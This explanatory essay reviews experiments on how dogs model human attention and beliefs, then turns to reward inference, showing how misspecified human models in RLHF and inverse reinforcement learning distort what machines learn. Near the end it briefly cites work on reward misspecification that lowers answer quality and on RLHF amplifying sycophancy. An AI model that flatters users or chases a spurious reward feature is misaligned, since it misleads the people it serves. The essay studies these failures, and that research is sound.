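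Most dogs, 61.5 per cent, ignored the adviser and went to the bucket where they had last seen food. But in the main experiment, 48 per cent of dogs followed the adviser who had missed the food being moved, and only 29 per cent followed the one who had watched it. In a control experiment, the adviser watched the move and then left the room, and 28 per cent followed her when she returned. It therefore mattered whether she was away when the food was moved, not just whether she had left and come back.

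*Are dogs sensitive to human mental states* (Royal Society, 2021) suggests that dogs may have seen the misinformed adviser's advice as a mistake "in good will" and the informed adviser's as deceitful. Huber and Lonardo call this idea highly speculative. They also mention that a dog could predict the adviser without any notion of belief by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

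Neither account fully explains the result. The rule predicts that the adviser will go to the first bucket, but a dog that has watched the food go into the second one has no reason to follow her. A dog that understands her false belief has no reason to follow her either, unless it also cares whether she means well. Even if the dogs attributed a mental state to her, it may have been not knowing that the food had moved, rather than a false belief about where it was.

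The direction of the effect also surprised the researchers. In an earlier experiment with toddlers and great apes, a man struggled to open a box that had once held a toy. If he had not seen the toy being moved to another box, toddlers and apes tended to fetch it for him from there. If he had seen the move, toddlers more often helped him open the empty box. Toddlers and apes thus tended to depart from the man's choice when he was mistaken, whereas most dogs became more likely to follow the adviser's choice when the adviser was mistaken.

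Terriers were the exception. Ten terriers in the main experiment had tended to follow the informed adviser more often than the mistaken one, so the researchers ran a follow-up with 40 terriers and 40 border collies. Among the terriers, 50 per cent followed the informed adviser and 20 per cent followed the mistaken one. Among the border collies, 30 per cent followed the informed adviser and 55 per cent followed the mistaken one. The researchers wondered whether breeders had made terriers less inclined to rely on people, since terriers traditionally hunt alone. But each condition had only about 20 terriers, so the difference is roughly ten dogs against four.

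Guran, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating belief understanding in children*, gave almost the same test to children aged five and six, with stickers instead of food. The children chose the bucket with the sticker in 66 per cent of trials when the adviser was mistaken and 55 per cent when she knew her advice was wrong. Most of the dogs showed the opposite pattern, but the difference between the children's two results was too small to be reliable. Most of these children passed standard spoken tests of false belief. If even they show no clear pattern on this test, dogs can hardly be expected to, and it is difficult to say which pattern would show that an animal understands what others believe.

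In some later studies, infants and chimpanzees searched longer in, or closer to, a place where another person wrongly believed there was a reward, which makes the dogs' pattern look normal. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, when someone else's view of a situation influences one's own choices even though it is irrelevant. If this explains the dogs' behavior, they did not have to judge whether the adviser was honest. But an account that could explain a result in either direction gains little support from the result that was found. There is firmer evidence that the dogs registered whether the adviser was there when the food moved.

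### When only sounds give it away

A dog can see whether a person is in the room. In *Is dogs' tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans' auditory perspective?*, Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025) removed that clue by having the adviser crouch with her face to the wall while the hider moved the food. The adviser could follow events only by the bells on the buckets' lids. The move was audible for some dogs, but for others the hider kept it quiet by taking off her shoes, opening the lids with great care and using bells without clappers on the second bucket.

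In a third condition, the adviser turned round and watched the silent move. Dogs that responded only to sounds would treat this like the false-belief condition, because they heard the same things in both. The researchers predicted in advance that dogs would instead treat it like the true-belief condition, as they would if they responded to what the adviser knew, and that more dogs would follow the adviser who had missed the move.

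| What the adviser could perceive | Dogs that followed her to the empty bucket |
|---|---|
| Heard the move (true belief) | 39% |
| Heard nothing of the move (false belief) | 50% |
| Watched the silent move (knowledge) | 38% |

The percentages were in the predicted order, but with 80 dogs in each condition the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen that number to detect a gap of about 20 points, like the one in 2021. They estimate that they would need about 140 dogs per condition to detect a gap as small as the one they found.

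When they combined these results with the 2021 data, the overall effect was significant. This support is weaker than it sounds, because they had drawn the hypothesis from the 2021 result. Taken alone, the new data suggest that dogs are worse at telling advisers apart when both behave the same way, as the behaviour-reading account predicts. The data don't rule out that dogs are slightly sensitive to what the adviser could hear.

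Dogs may also have assumed that a woman who faces a wall and never reacts isn't listening. During practice rounds, she had always recommended the right bucket after hearing the bells, which gave the dogs some reason to think she was listening. Huber still recommends that future studies first check whether dogs understand that a person with her back turned can hear.

### Carrots behind a curtain

The stealing experiments with barriers and lamps kept a person in the room, but Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues removed the person. An experimenter first forbade each dog to eat from two plates. In a separate exploration trial, she sat behind a curtain chopping carrots, and the dog could see her through a gap from one plate but not from the other.

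She was absent during the test, and the dogs were free to steal. A loudspeaker played the sound of chopping to 36 dogs and street noise to another 37. Of the dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the plate from which they had not been able to see her. Of the dogs that heard street noise, 20 did, about as many as expected by chance.

No eyes, face or posture could have guided these dogs. They had to connect the sound with the experimenter and remember, from a single trial, where they had been able to see her. That is more than a reaction to a visible cue, but it has a rich and a lean explanation:

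- **Rich:** she can see me at the plate where I saw her.
- **Lean:** she reacts to me at places where I can see her.

The explanations predict the same choice because when a dog can see a person's face, the person can usually see the dog. Pet dogs have years to learn the lean rule.

An even simpler possibility is that dogs that associate chopping with food went to the plate that was out of sight because it was also closer to the sound. The researchers think this unlikely, because most owners don't chop dog food and a dog drawn by the sound should have gone to the gap to look. They accept that testing dogs with a sound they have never heard before would settle the point.

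Huber favours the rich explanation, partly because of an experiment in which Kaminski and colleagues asked dogs to fetch a toy. The dog could see two toys, one behind a transparent barrier and one behind an opaque one. When the experimenter could see only the toy behind the transparent barrier, dogs brought that one about 73 per cent of the time. When she could see both, they brought it about 52 per cent of the time. The dog's own view was the same in both cases, so a rule about what the dog can see doesn't explain the difference. But dogs also brought the toy behind the transparent barrier about 62 per cent of the time when the experimenter could see neither toy, so much of the preference may have had nothing to do with her view. In a second test, the eight dogs showed no preference for a toy that she had earlier watched someone put down.

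### Tunnels that look alike

Heyes had proposed a way around the problem of observable cues. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike except for colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets a person wearing one of the pairs. Her eyes and posture don't show whether she can see, so the animal has to judge from its own experience with the goggles.

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, adapted the idea with two tunnels, one blue and one yellow. One contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one, and dogs explored both from the side where the experimenter would later be. They could not see the screens from their own starting point, but they remembered them. When the experimenter made chopping sounds out of view, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the transparent tunnel, where they could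 look at her.

In the first experiment, she looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket at the far end. The dogs first glanced to the side she was looking at in 60 per cent of trials, but it made no difference whether she could see through the tunnel. In the second, she forbade 60 other dogs to take either of two treats, then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. The dogs took longer to steal than when she left the room, so her presence mattered to them, but they did not favour the treat behind the opaque screen. Another team ran its own version of the test and also found no sign that dogs used their own experience in this way.

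These failures count against mind reading, but they are also hard to reconcile with the lean explanation of the carrot experiment. A dog that avoids places from which it can see the experimenter should also have avoided the transparent tunnel, through which it could have seen her. The dogs may have had little motive to avoid it, since they could eat both treats, nothing happened if they took the visible one first, and the curtain may have made the experimenter seem unable to stop them.

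### What a dog's model seems to contain

The best-supported part of the dog's model of people is its sensitivity to visible attention. Dogs distinguish people who face an event from people who turn away, cover their eyes or leave, both when cooperating and when stealing. In the 2021 experiment, they also kept track of who was present when something happened, and the carrot experiment suggests that they can use a memory to anticipate a person they can't see. There is mixed evidence that dogs represent what someone sees, rather than only responding to the cues that usually go with seeing, and weaker evidence that they represent beliefs.

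This is a much better model of people than one that treats the household as a wolf pack, though it is probably simpler than many owners imagine. None of these experiments shows that dogs hold a false model of people, but some of the rules that would explain the results have exceptions. For example, "she reacts where I can see her" works in most kitchens, but it fails if the owner has installed a camera. A dog that takes a sausage in view of the camera may wrongly expect that the owner can't find out, or it may have no expectation about cameras at all.

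To separate the rich explanation from the lean one, researchers need a situation in which the experimenter can see the dog but the dog can't see her. They could use two screens that both look opaque from the dog's side, one of which is transparent from the experimenter's side. The dog would first learn which one by standing on her side. A dog that follows the lean rule would treat both screens as equally safe to steal behind, while a dog that considers what the experimenter sees would choose the one that is opaque from both sides. Chimpanzees have passed a similar test that used box lids.

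A failure would be informative only if the dogs had first shown, with ordinary barriers, that they prefer to steal unseen, and if the experimenter stepped in whenever she could see them stealing. The first choice with the new screens would matter most, because after that a dog could learn which screen is safe. Even a dog that passed might be thinking about whether the line between a person's face and the food is clear, rather than about seeing as an experience. But it would have used what it knew about people correctly when relying on its own view would have led it to the wrong choice.

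## Where dogs' cooperation breaks down

A dog that understood people perfectly could still fail them because it was frightened, distracted or unable to open a door. One way to judge whether a poor model of people caused a failure is to imagine correcting only the dog's beliefs about the person, leaving its sense of smell, temperament and training unchanged. If the dog would then have done the right thing, the poor model was the cause.

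### When a familiar signal misleads

Pet dogs learn that a pointing hand usually leads to something good. In *When dogs seem to lose their nose*, Szetei, Miklósi and colleagues (2003) tested what dogs do when it doesn't. Each dog chose between two hiding places, one of which held food. Some dogs could smell the food and others had watched a person hide it, and both groups did better than chance when nobody pointed. But when a person pointed at the wrong place, the dogs tended to go there. Dogs that had only smelled the food followed the pointing more often than dogs that had seen the food hidden, though even those that had seen it did worse than when nobody pointed.

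The dogs could find the food by smell when nobody pointed, so a poor sense of smell doesn't explain this. Whether a better model of people would have helped depends on what pointing means to a dog. If the dog takes it as information ("the food is there"), it has wrongly trusted a person over its own nose, and would have found the food if it had known the person was mistaken. If it takes pointing as a command ("go there"), it has obeyed. It may know where the food is, and most owners would call its behaviour good.

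Evidence supports both readings. In *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person pointed at one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions. Dogs preferred the place she had pointed at over the toy she had pointed at, which fits reading the gesture as a command. In another experiment, dogs that followed a pointing gesture to an empty spot kept searching it, as if they expected to find something.

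Völter and colleagues fitted 20 pet dogs with goggles that recorded where they looked. When a person pretended to throw a ball towards a bowl, the dogs looked in that direction but did not look at the bowl itself any more often. When the person both pointed and looked at the bowl, the dogs looked at it for longer and chose it more often than expected by chance. Dogs therefore seem to connect pointing with a particular object, though they could still be taking it as a command to go to that object.

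*How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* describes a study in which dogs followed children's pointing as often as adults', and ignored both when they had better information. A person's authority may therefore matter less than it would if dogs treated pointing as an order. *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* cites research suggesting that dogs also adjust to how reliable a person seems, so experience can correct misplaced trust.

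Human signals can lead dogs to search for an object in the wrong place, even when they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. In a classic test, an adult repeatedly hides an object in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another. Ten-month-old infants keep searching the first place. Topal, Erdőhegyi and colleagues (2009) gave dogs a version of this test in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*. The dogs searched the wrong place in 75 per cent of trials when the person addressed them with communicative signals, 39 per cent when she did not, and 17 per cent when the hiding was not social. Hand-reared wolves did not show this pattern.

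The dogs made few errors without social contact, which suggests that they could usually remember the second hiding place. Perhaps they took the person's signals as an instruction to search the first place. According to National Geographic's *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake*, infants kept making the error when a new person took charge, but dogs behaved as though the rules had changed with the person. We would expect this if the dogs had learned what a particular person wanted. If so, a more accurate model of her wishes would have prevented the error.

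A dog might also watch a talkative person's face and pay less attention to the object, and understanding her better would not prevent that. Researchers in Iowa and Indiana challenged the original interpretation, and Medical Xpress' *A new take on why social cues confuse babies and dogs* (2009) describes their findings as a sign that babies and dogs may be less clever than that interpretation implied. Another critic argued in *Comment on "Differential sensitivity to human communication"* (2010) that the search task was atypical and the non-social version was an inadequate control. The objection to the control weakens the contrast with the 17 per cent, but it doesn't affect the difference between 39 and 75 per cent, because a person hid the object both times.

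A face turned towards a dog is another signal that can lose its usual meaning. In *Can your dog read your mind?* (2011), Udell, Dorey and Wynne tested pet dogs, stray dogs from shelters and hand-reared wolves. Two people holding food called the animal's name at the same time. One could see the animal, while the other had her back turned, a book in front of her face, a camera in front of her eyes or a bucket over her head. Only the person who could see the animal gave it food.

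Pet dogs, shelter dogs and wolves all preferred the person who could see them when the other person had turned her back. Scientific American's *Fido Might Not Know What You Do and Do Not See* gives median scores of 9 out of 10 for pet dogs and wolves, and 7 for shelter dogs. When the other person had a book instead, only the pet dogs did better than chance, and when she had a camera, no group did. Udell and colleagues attributed the pattern to experience, since all the animals had seen people's backs but only pets were likely to have lived with people who read books.

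Experience with each object may not explain everything, because the pet dogs also did better than chance with the bucket. They can't have met many people with buckets on their heads, though they may have preferred visible eyes in general, or learned during the test which person rewarded them. The camera result may not be a failure because, as Udell and colleagues pointed out, a photographer can see a dog through the lens and may reward it for looking at her.

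When dogs did go to someone who couldn't see them, a more accurate model of what she could see might have led them to choose the other person. But that might not have been enough, because the woman under the bucket had just called the dog by name while holding food, which is a fair reason to go to her.

### When the handler is mistaken

More than a century ago, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unconscious movements by the questioner and the audience. Detection dogs could be influenced in the same way. A handler who wrongly believes that a suitcase contains drugs might slow down beside it, and the dog might respond to the handler rather than to a scent.

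*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 handlers with their drug or explosives dogs. Each team made eight short searches. None of the search areas contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. In half of the searches, a paper marker showed the handler where a scent supposedly was. To attract the dogs, the researchers also hid food or a toy in half of the searches, sometimes at the marker.

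The teams produced 225 false alerts in 144 searches. In searches with a marker, handlers reported more alerts beside it than elsewhere, and the markers influenced where the alerts occurred more than the food and toys did. But the average number of alerts did not differ between the types of search, so the markers help explain where the false alerts occurred but not why there were so many. Searches with no alerts were more common when there was no marker.

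UC Davis Health (2011) presented the result as a sign that dogs are sensitive to social cues. The experiment cannot establish this, because the handlers decided what counted as an alert and nobody separately analysed the dogs' behaviour. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, distinguish a handler who cues a dog to alert from one who reports an alert that never happened. They describe a Nebraska trooper who said his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely, though he admitted that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would recognise this sign. The dog had learned to scratch at the source of a scent but had not scratched. The court insisted on a sign that others could observe.

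A handler can make this mistake honestly. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* said they have to use their judgement because a dog's response may be subtle or ambiguous. If Lit's handlers mistook an ordinary sniff beside a marker for an alert, the dogs had done nothing wrong, and the handlers needed a better model of their dogs.

If the handlers did cue the dogs, a dog may have trusted its handler's apparent confidence too much. Knowing that he was only guessing would then have helped. But a dog could also be quite sure there was nothing to smell and sit anyway, because sitting where the handler pauses has earned it a ball before. Correcting its belief about the handler's knowledge would not change that, so trainers would have to stop rewarding false alerts.

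In a later study, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020), DeChant, Ford and Hall filmed 20 professional teams and 39 teams that search for scents as a sport. Each team searched three areas, and the last had no scent. Half of the handlers knew that there were two scents across the three areas and that one area had none. The others didn't know how many scents there were. In the empty area, 40 per cent of professional teams and 51 per cent of sport teams gave a false alert, and what the handlers knew made no reliable difference.

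The handler's knowledge did affect how the sport teams searched. When the handler did not know how many scents there were, the teams searched the empty area about 69 seconds longer, and the dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often. Yet handlers in both groups reported similar expectations of finding something there. Two of the eight sport handlers who had already found both scents, and knew there were no more, still called an alert. The study therefore shows little about what happens when a handler firmly believes that drugs are in a particular spot, as Lit's handlers had reason to.

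The films also showed teams missing real scents. In these cases, professional dogs had sniffed the scent's location for about 9.5 seconds longer than a similar spot nearby, and sport dogs for about 3 seconds longer. Many of the dogs had apparently noticed something but not given a signal their handlers could read. A better model of people might help a dog realise that its handler hadn't understood, but clearer alert training would solve the problem more directly.

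Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012), in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, looked for unconscious influence in a simpler setting. Owners sat behind their pet dogs while an experimenter pointed at one of two pots. Both pots always contained food, but the owners believed that only one did. The 69 dogs made about 20 choices each, in four groups:

| What the owner saw and believed | What the dogs did |
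|---|---|
| Wore a blindfold and earphones | Followed the pointing |
| Believed the food was in the pot the experimenter pointed at | Followed the pointing |
| Believed the food was in the other pot | Followed the pointing |
| Believed she knew which pot held the food, with no pointing | Chose at chance |

Dogs in the three groups that saw pointing followed it to a similar extent, and their owners' beliefs had no detectable effect on their choices. This does not show that dogs ignore slight cues from their owners, because the owners were told not to influence their dogs and the researchers did not measure whether the owners gave such cues.

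In a second experiment, 31 owners deliberately tried to send their dogs to a pot, using gestures and commands. When the experimenter didn't point, 10 of 16 dogs reliably went where their owners sent them. When the experimenter first pointed at the other pot, only 2 of 15 did, and none of the 15 reliably followed the experimenter. So a stranger's gesture could disrupt a clear instruction from the dog's own principal. If the dogs were unsure whom to obey, understanding whose wishes counted would have helped them. But both pots contained food, so the dogs had no reason to work this out.

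The two 2012 experiments do not contradict Lit's. When a pet dog puts its nose in a pot, anyone can see its choice, but a detection dog's alert often needs interpreting. Detection handlers also move around with their dogs and, over years, can unintentionally teach them to attend to a pause or a tightened lead.

### When the owner needs something new

Dogs that search for drugs are trained for the task, but Krista Macpherson and William Roberts (2006) tested what pet dogs would do in an emergency they had not been trained for. Some owners pretended to have a heart attack, and others pretended to be trapped under a fallen bookcase and called for help. None of the dogs went to a nearby bystander for help.

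Macpherson and Roberts concluded that the dogs did not understand the emergency or the need to fetch someone. To get help, a dog has to recognise that its owner is in trouble, expect that the bystander can help, realise that the bystander may not know, and find a way to tell them. A more accurate model of both people might have helped the dogs understand what the bystander could do and didn't know, but a dog may have no signal for telling them. Some dogs may also not have been fooled, since an owner pretending to be trapped under a bookcase may smell and sound much as usual.

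Joshua Van Bourg, Clive Wynne and a colleague (2020) gave dogs a more direct way to help. An owner sat inside a large box and called out in distress, and the dog could free the owner by opening a light door. About a third of the 60 dogs did so, roughly as many as the 19 that opened the box when it held food instead. Of those 19, 16 also released their distressed owners. Most of the dogs that left their owners in the box had apparently not worked out how to open it, so a better understanding of the owner's distress would not have helped them.

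Sixteen dogs opened the box when the owner sat inside calmly reading aloud, so the wish for company explains part of the result. But when the researchers controlled for dogs' ability to open the box, dogs were more likely to release a distressed owner. Dogs also showed more stress when their owners were distressed. They may have become somewhat distressed themselves and tried to reach the owner without understanding that the owner was trapped. This response can free an owner from a box, because opening the box to reach the owner also lets them out. It doesn't help an owner under a bookcase, because the dog can already reach them.

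### Teaching a dog to refuse

A guide dog's owner may tell it to cross in front of a car she hasn't noticed. Here too the principal is mistaken, but the dog's trainers expect this mistake. In the 1930s, staff at The Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school, prepared dogs to disobey such commands and called this "intelligent disobedience". *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) describes how they did it.

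The Seeing Eye mostly used German shepherds. Police and military trainers had taught the breed to obey unconditionally, partly through fear, but the school needed dogs that would walk ahead of a person and sometimes disobey. Instructors spent the first week playing with a new dog, feeding it, and grooming it once it tolerated their touch, so that it would depend on them as companions. They then gave commands such as "forward" in a friendly tone. The head trainer, Jack Humphrey, wanted the dog to take a command as a request to carry out if it was safe. Instructors rewarded dogs with praise for safe decisions as well as for obedience.

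Guide dog schools commonly teach dogs to refuse unsafe commands by staging near misses. A trainer tells the dog to go forward while a colleague drives a car across their path. The trainer stops the dog if it steps out and praises it if it holds still or backs away. After enough practice, the dog disobeys the command when a car is approaching.

A guide dog with a rich model of its blind owner could refuse to lead her into the path of a car by reasoning that she can't see it, doesn't want to be hit, and would therefore want the dog to refuse. A trained dog only needs to notice the car. It learns to refuse from trainers who can see the traffic, so what it learns need not involve blindness. The skill is therefore compatible with Gaunet's experiments, in which guide dogs begged from blind owners much as pet dogs begged from sighted ones.

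The owner has to trust a refusal whose cause she can't see. If the dog often stopped for squirrels, she might start to overrule it. Craigon and colleagues interviewed 63 guide dog owners and found that they valued safe behaviour around traffic most. The owners also valued consistency, which guide dog organisations did not prioritise in their assessments.

Ensminger and Papet recommend that training and testing for detection dogs always include searches with no target scent, so that dog and handler practise finding nothing. If the handler doesn't know which searches are empty, the dog can also learn not to alert just because the handler seems hopeful. DeChant and colleagues found no clear link between how often handlers said they trained this way and their teams' false alerts, but the study was small and relied on handlers' memories.

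### Less practice, another place, another person

Dogs that live in kennels often do badly with even simple human signals. In *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues*, shelter dogs failed to use a brief pointing gesture from a distance to find food, while wolves that had daily contact with people succeeded without training. One explanation is that dogs have to learn from experience that a pointing hand leads to food. If so, the shelter dogs' model of people is incomplete rather than wrong, and teaching them what pointing means should be enough to fix the problem.

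But dogs tested outdoors also failed, while pet dogs tested indoors succeeded. If the outdoor dogs had lived with people too, they probably didn't fail because they were ignorant of pointing. More interesting smells and sights may have distracted them. A shelter dog could also be anxious or distracted, so its failure does not prove that it knows less about people. *Test sensitivity is important for detecting variability in pointing comprehension in canines* shows that researchers still disagreed about how much of dogs' skill comes from experience.

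Dogs' ways of life also differ between countries, and *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* reports tests of whether dogs in five countries followed human pointing. Success ranged from 76 per cent in Germany to 59 per cent in Vanuatu, where the dogs did not reliably beat chance, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant. In a second test, dogs showed their owners where food was, and the owners found it 82 per cent of the time in Vanuatu and 56 per cent in Germany. A dog that follows few human signals may therefore still have an owner who understands it well.

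A skilled dog can also stop working when its principal changes. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs searched with two handlers. With the second handler, they found fewer targets, were more distracted and lowered their tails more often, and three of them did not work at all. The dogs had not forgotten the scents, and they could evidently tell the two people apart. They may have wrongly expected the second handler to treat them badly or withhold rewards, in which case a more accurate model would have helped. But if they were just uneasy with someone they did not know well, they needed time with that person more than better information.

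## How wrong assumptions about people distort what a machine learns from them

A machine that learns what people want by watching them needs time, but watching for longer helps only if it interprets their behavior correctly. If it is wrong about how people choose, more evidence can make it more confident in a false conclusion.

### From choices to wishes

In *reward inference*, a machine infers from a person's choices how much she values each outcome, so that it can act for her in new situations. It can't do this from her choices alone. For example, a man who loses at chess every evening may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. The machine therefore has to assume something about how choices relate to wishes, and researchers call a mismatch between that assumption and real behaviour *misspecification*.

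The usual assumption is the *Boltzmann model*, in which people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes choose something else. The chance of each option is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably people pick what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always take the best option. With two options, the difference in value is

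*d* = ln(odds of choosing the first) / β.

Chatbot developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program finds the values that best explain their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high values.

Suppose a household robot sees its owner choose tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds, 0.73/0.27, is about 1. If the robot assumes β = 1, it concludes that tea is worth 1 unit more to her than coffee. If β is really 0.2, perhaps because she chooses half asleep, the true difference is 5 units. The robot ranks the drinks correctly either way. But one morning the coffee is ready and tea would require a trip to the shop, which subtracts 2 units. The robot brings coffee, although the trip would have left her 3 units better off.

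Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a wrong β does not change how a machine ranks possible plans, because it multiplies every value by the same factor. The robot went wrong because it knew the cost of the trip from another source. If it had also learned that cost from her choices, it would have estimated it at 0.4 instead of 2 and gone to the shop. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found the same for a robot that adopts only the values that best fit a person's orders. A robot that also has prior expectations about those values can make mistakes, because the expectations have their own scale.

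### A habit that looks like a preference

The parameter β describes how often people slip, but not whether they tend to slip in one direction. Suppose the owner prefers coffee by 0.5 units but habitually takes the nearer cup, which is always tea. If the habit adds 1.5 units to tea, she chooses as if she preferred tea by 1 unit, so she again picks it 73 per cent of the time. A robot whose model leaves out the habit will infer that she prefers tea.

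| Position of the cups | How often she really takes tea | What the robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Tea nearer | 73% | 73% |
| Both equally near | 38% | 73% |
| Coffee nearer | 12% | 73% |

If the tea were nearer at every breakfast for a year, the robot would only become more certain that she prefers tea. Its error would show when someone moved the cups, or when the robot started handing her the drink and brought tea every day.

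Chatbot training can go wrong in the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a learned reward that mixes what makes an answer acceptable with a feature that people's choices happened to favour, much as the owner's choices favoured nearness. If that feature no longer accompanies acceptable answers when the system is in use, training the system on that reward can lower the share of answers people accept.

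*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a fixed β wrongly treats every departure from people's values as random noise. It proposes varying β so that choices count for less when bias has probably distorted them. This would help the robot if it also saw some breakfasts with the cups side by side. If the tea were nearer every time, a lower β would make the error worse. At β = 0.2, the best fit to her choices would be a 5-unit preference for tea.

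Some preferences do not fit any single scale of values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in two groups. By one measure, people lean towards the first group when they compare an answer from each, but the reward that best fits their choices is lower on average for that group.

### How nearly right the model has to be

The tea example involves a large error in the model of a person, but a small error can also lead a machine to infer values that are badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for cases where people choose from a continuous range. However small the error in the model, they could construct a person whose real values were very far from the inferred ones.

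Hong and colleagues' construction depends on tiny quirks. Suppose a robot sees its owner pour exactly 40 millilitres of milk into her tea and infers that she likes milk. She may in fact dislike milk and usually pour almost none, but have an odd tendency to stop at exactly 40. This quirk hardly affects her overall behaviour, so the robot's general model of her is almost perfect, but the quirk produced the only evidence the robot has. The proof places a quirk like this at every choice in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

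They also proved a more encouraging result for people whose choices are "strongly log-concave". Roughly, this means that if an option becomes less popular as something else gains value, it doesn't become popular again as that value rises further. Let θ be the person's true values and θ̂ the inferred ones. Let *D* be the average gap between the real and assumed chances of each choice, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then the expected squared error is bounded by

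E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *c* is larger when choices respond more sharply to values. The bound is linear, so halving *D* halves the largest possible squared error.

Even a small error can matter when a preference is weak. The owner prefers coffee by 0.5 units, so if the habit of taking the nearer cup were worth 0.3, the robot would infer a preference of only 0.2, which is wrong but harmless. If the habit were worth more than 0.5, the robot would get the ranking backwards.

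Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people playing the video game Lunar Lander. The machine had to infer where the landing pad was. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed skilful flying could mistake the crash site for the target. As the researchers brought the assumed model closer to the players' real behaviour, the machine located the pad more accurately. This result is encouraging, but the machine had only one number to infer, and the researchers used a program that imitated the ten players as a group.

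The risk of wrong conclusions also depends on which model the machine assumes. Skalse and Abate found that the least robust model assumes people always choose the best option, because any departure from it can lead to wrong conclusions. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The owner with the nearer cup doesn't meet this condition, since she usually took the drink she liked less.

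The common models of behaviour are much more fragile if the machine is wrong about how a person weighs the future or how she thinks the world works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even the smallest error of this kind can produce a very large error in the inferred values, though they had at first expected small errors to do little damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that most models of behaviour share this weakness.

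Suppose, for example, that the owner values a reward 90 per cent as much if it comes one step later, but the machine assumes 91 per cent. The machine might wrongly attribute to her 91 units of pleasure on entering the kitchen and 100 units of displeasure on leaving it a step later. On the machine's assumption these cancel out (91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0), so nothing in her behaviour could rule them out. With her real weighting, each visit is worth 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1 unit. If both feelings were a thousand times stronger, the remainder could outweigh everything she actually wants.

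A sensible machine would not attribute such enormous hidden feelings to anyone. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the wishes a machine considers might avoid the problem, provided the limits don't exclude what the person really wants. Their worst-case results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which describes the average case and requires a condition on people's choices. But Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when that condition holds, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

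A machine also cannot easily learn the right model of people from the same choices. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that looking for the simplest joint explanation of someone's wishes and behaviour is not enough to identify both.

### Options the person never noticed

A machine can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes she compared the two packets, it concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

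Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids with patches of lava, and gave a robot a wrong list of the routes each person had considered. In a typical trial, the robot did no worse than it would have with the right list. It did worst when the person had not considered the best route and the robot's list also lacked some routes she had considered. The average loss was then 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything she had considered plus something better.

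Suppose a person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list omits the worse route and adds several better ones, her choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that she wants to reach lava. A few such errors account for most of the high average, with the largest loss at nearly 25 points. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a long list is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. That advice would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to include an option the shopper had never considered.

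### People who teach and people who are still learning

People may act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and its owner crosses the garden by the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who just wants to get across is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while someone who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass. A "literal" robot, which assumes she is just crossing, raises the probability that grass is forbidden from one half to two thirds. A "pedagogic" robot, which assumes she is teaching, raises it to one.

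Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that when a person and a robot share a goal, it is safer for the robot to wrongly assume that the person isn't teaching than to wrongly assume that she is. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, so the pair does at least as well as if she weren't. With someone who isn't teaching, no robot does better than the literal one, because its behaviour is the best response to such a person. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot, which assumes it is being taught, with someone who isn't teaching.

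They checked this on data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route. The pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are trying to teach it, did badly with people who weren't, as the proof predicted. More surprisingly, it had no advantage over the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, although its model predicted their behaviour better than the literal model did. Some of these people may have acted as if no one were learning from them, but simulations suggested that this explained only part of the result.

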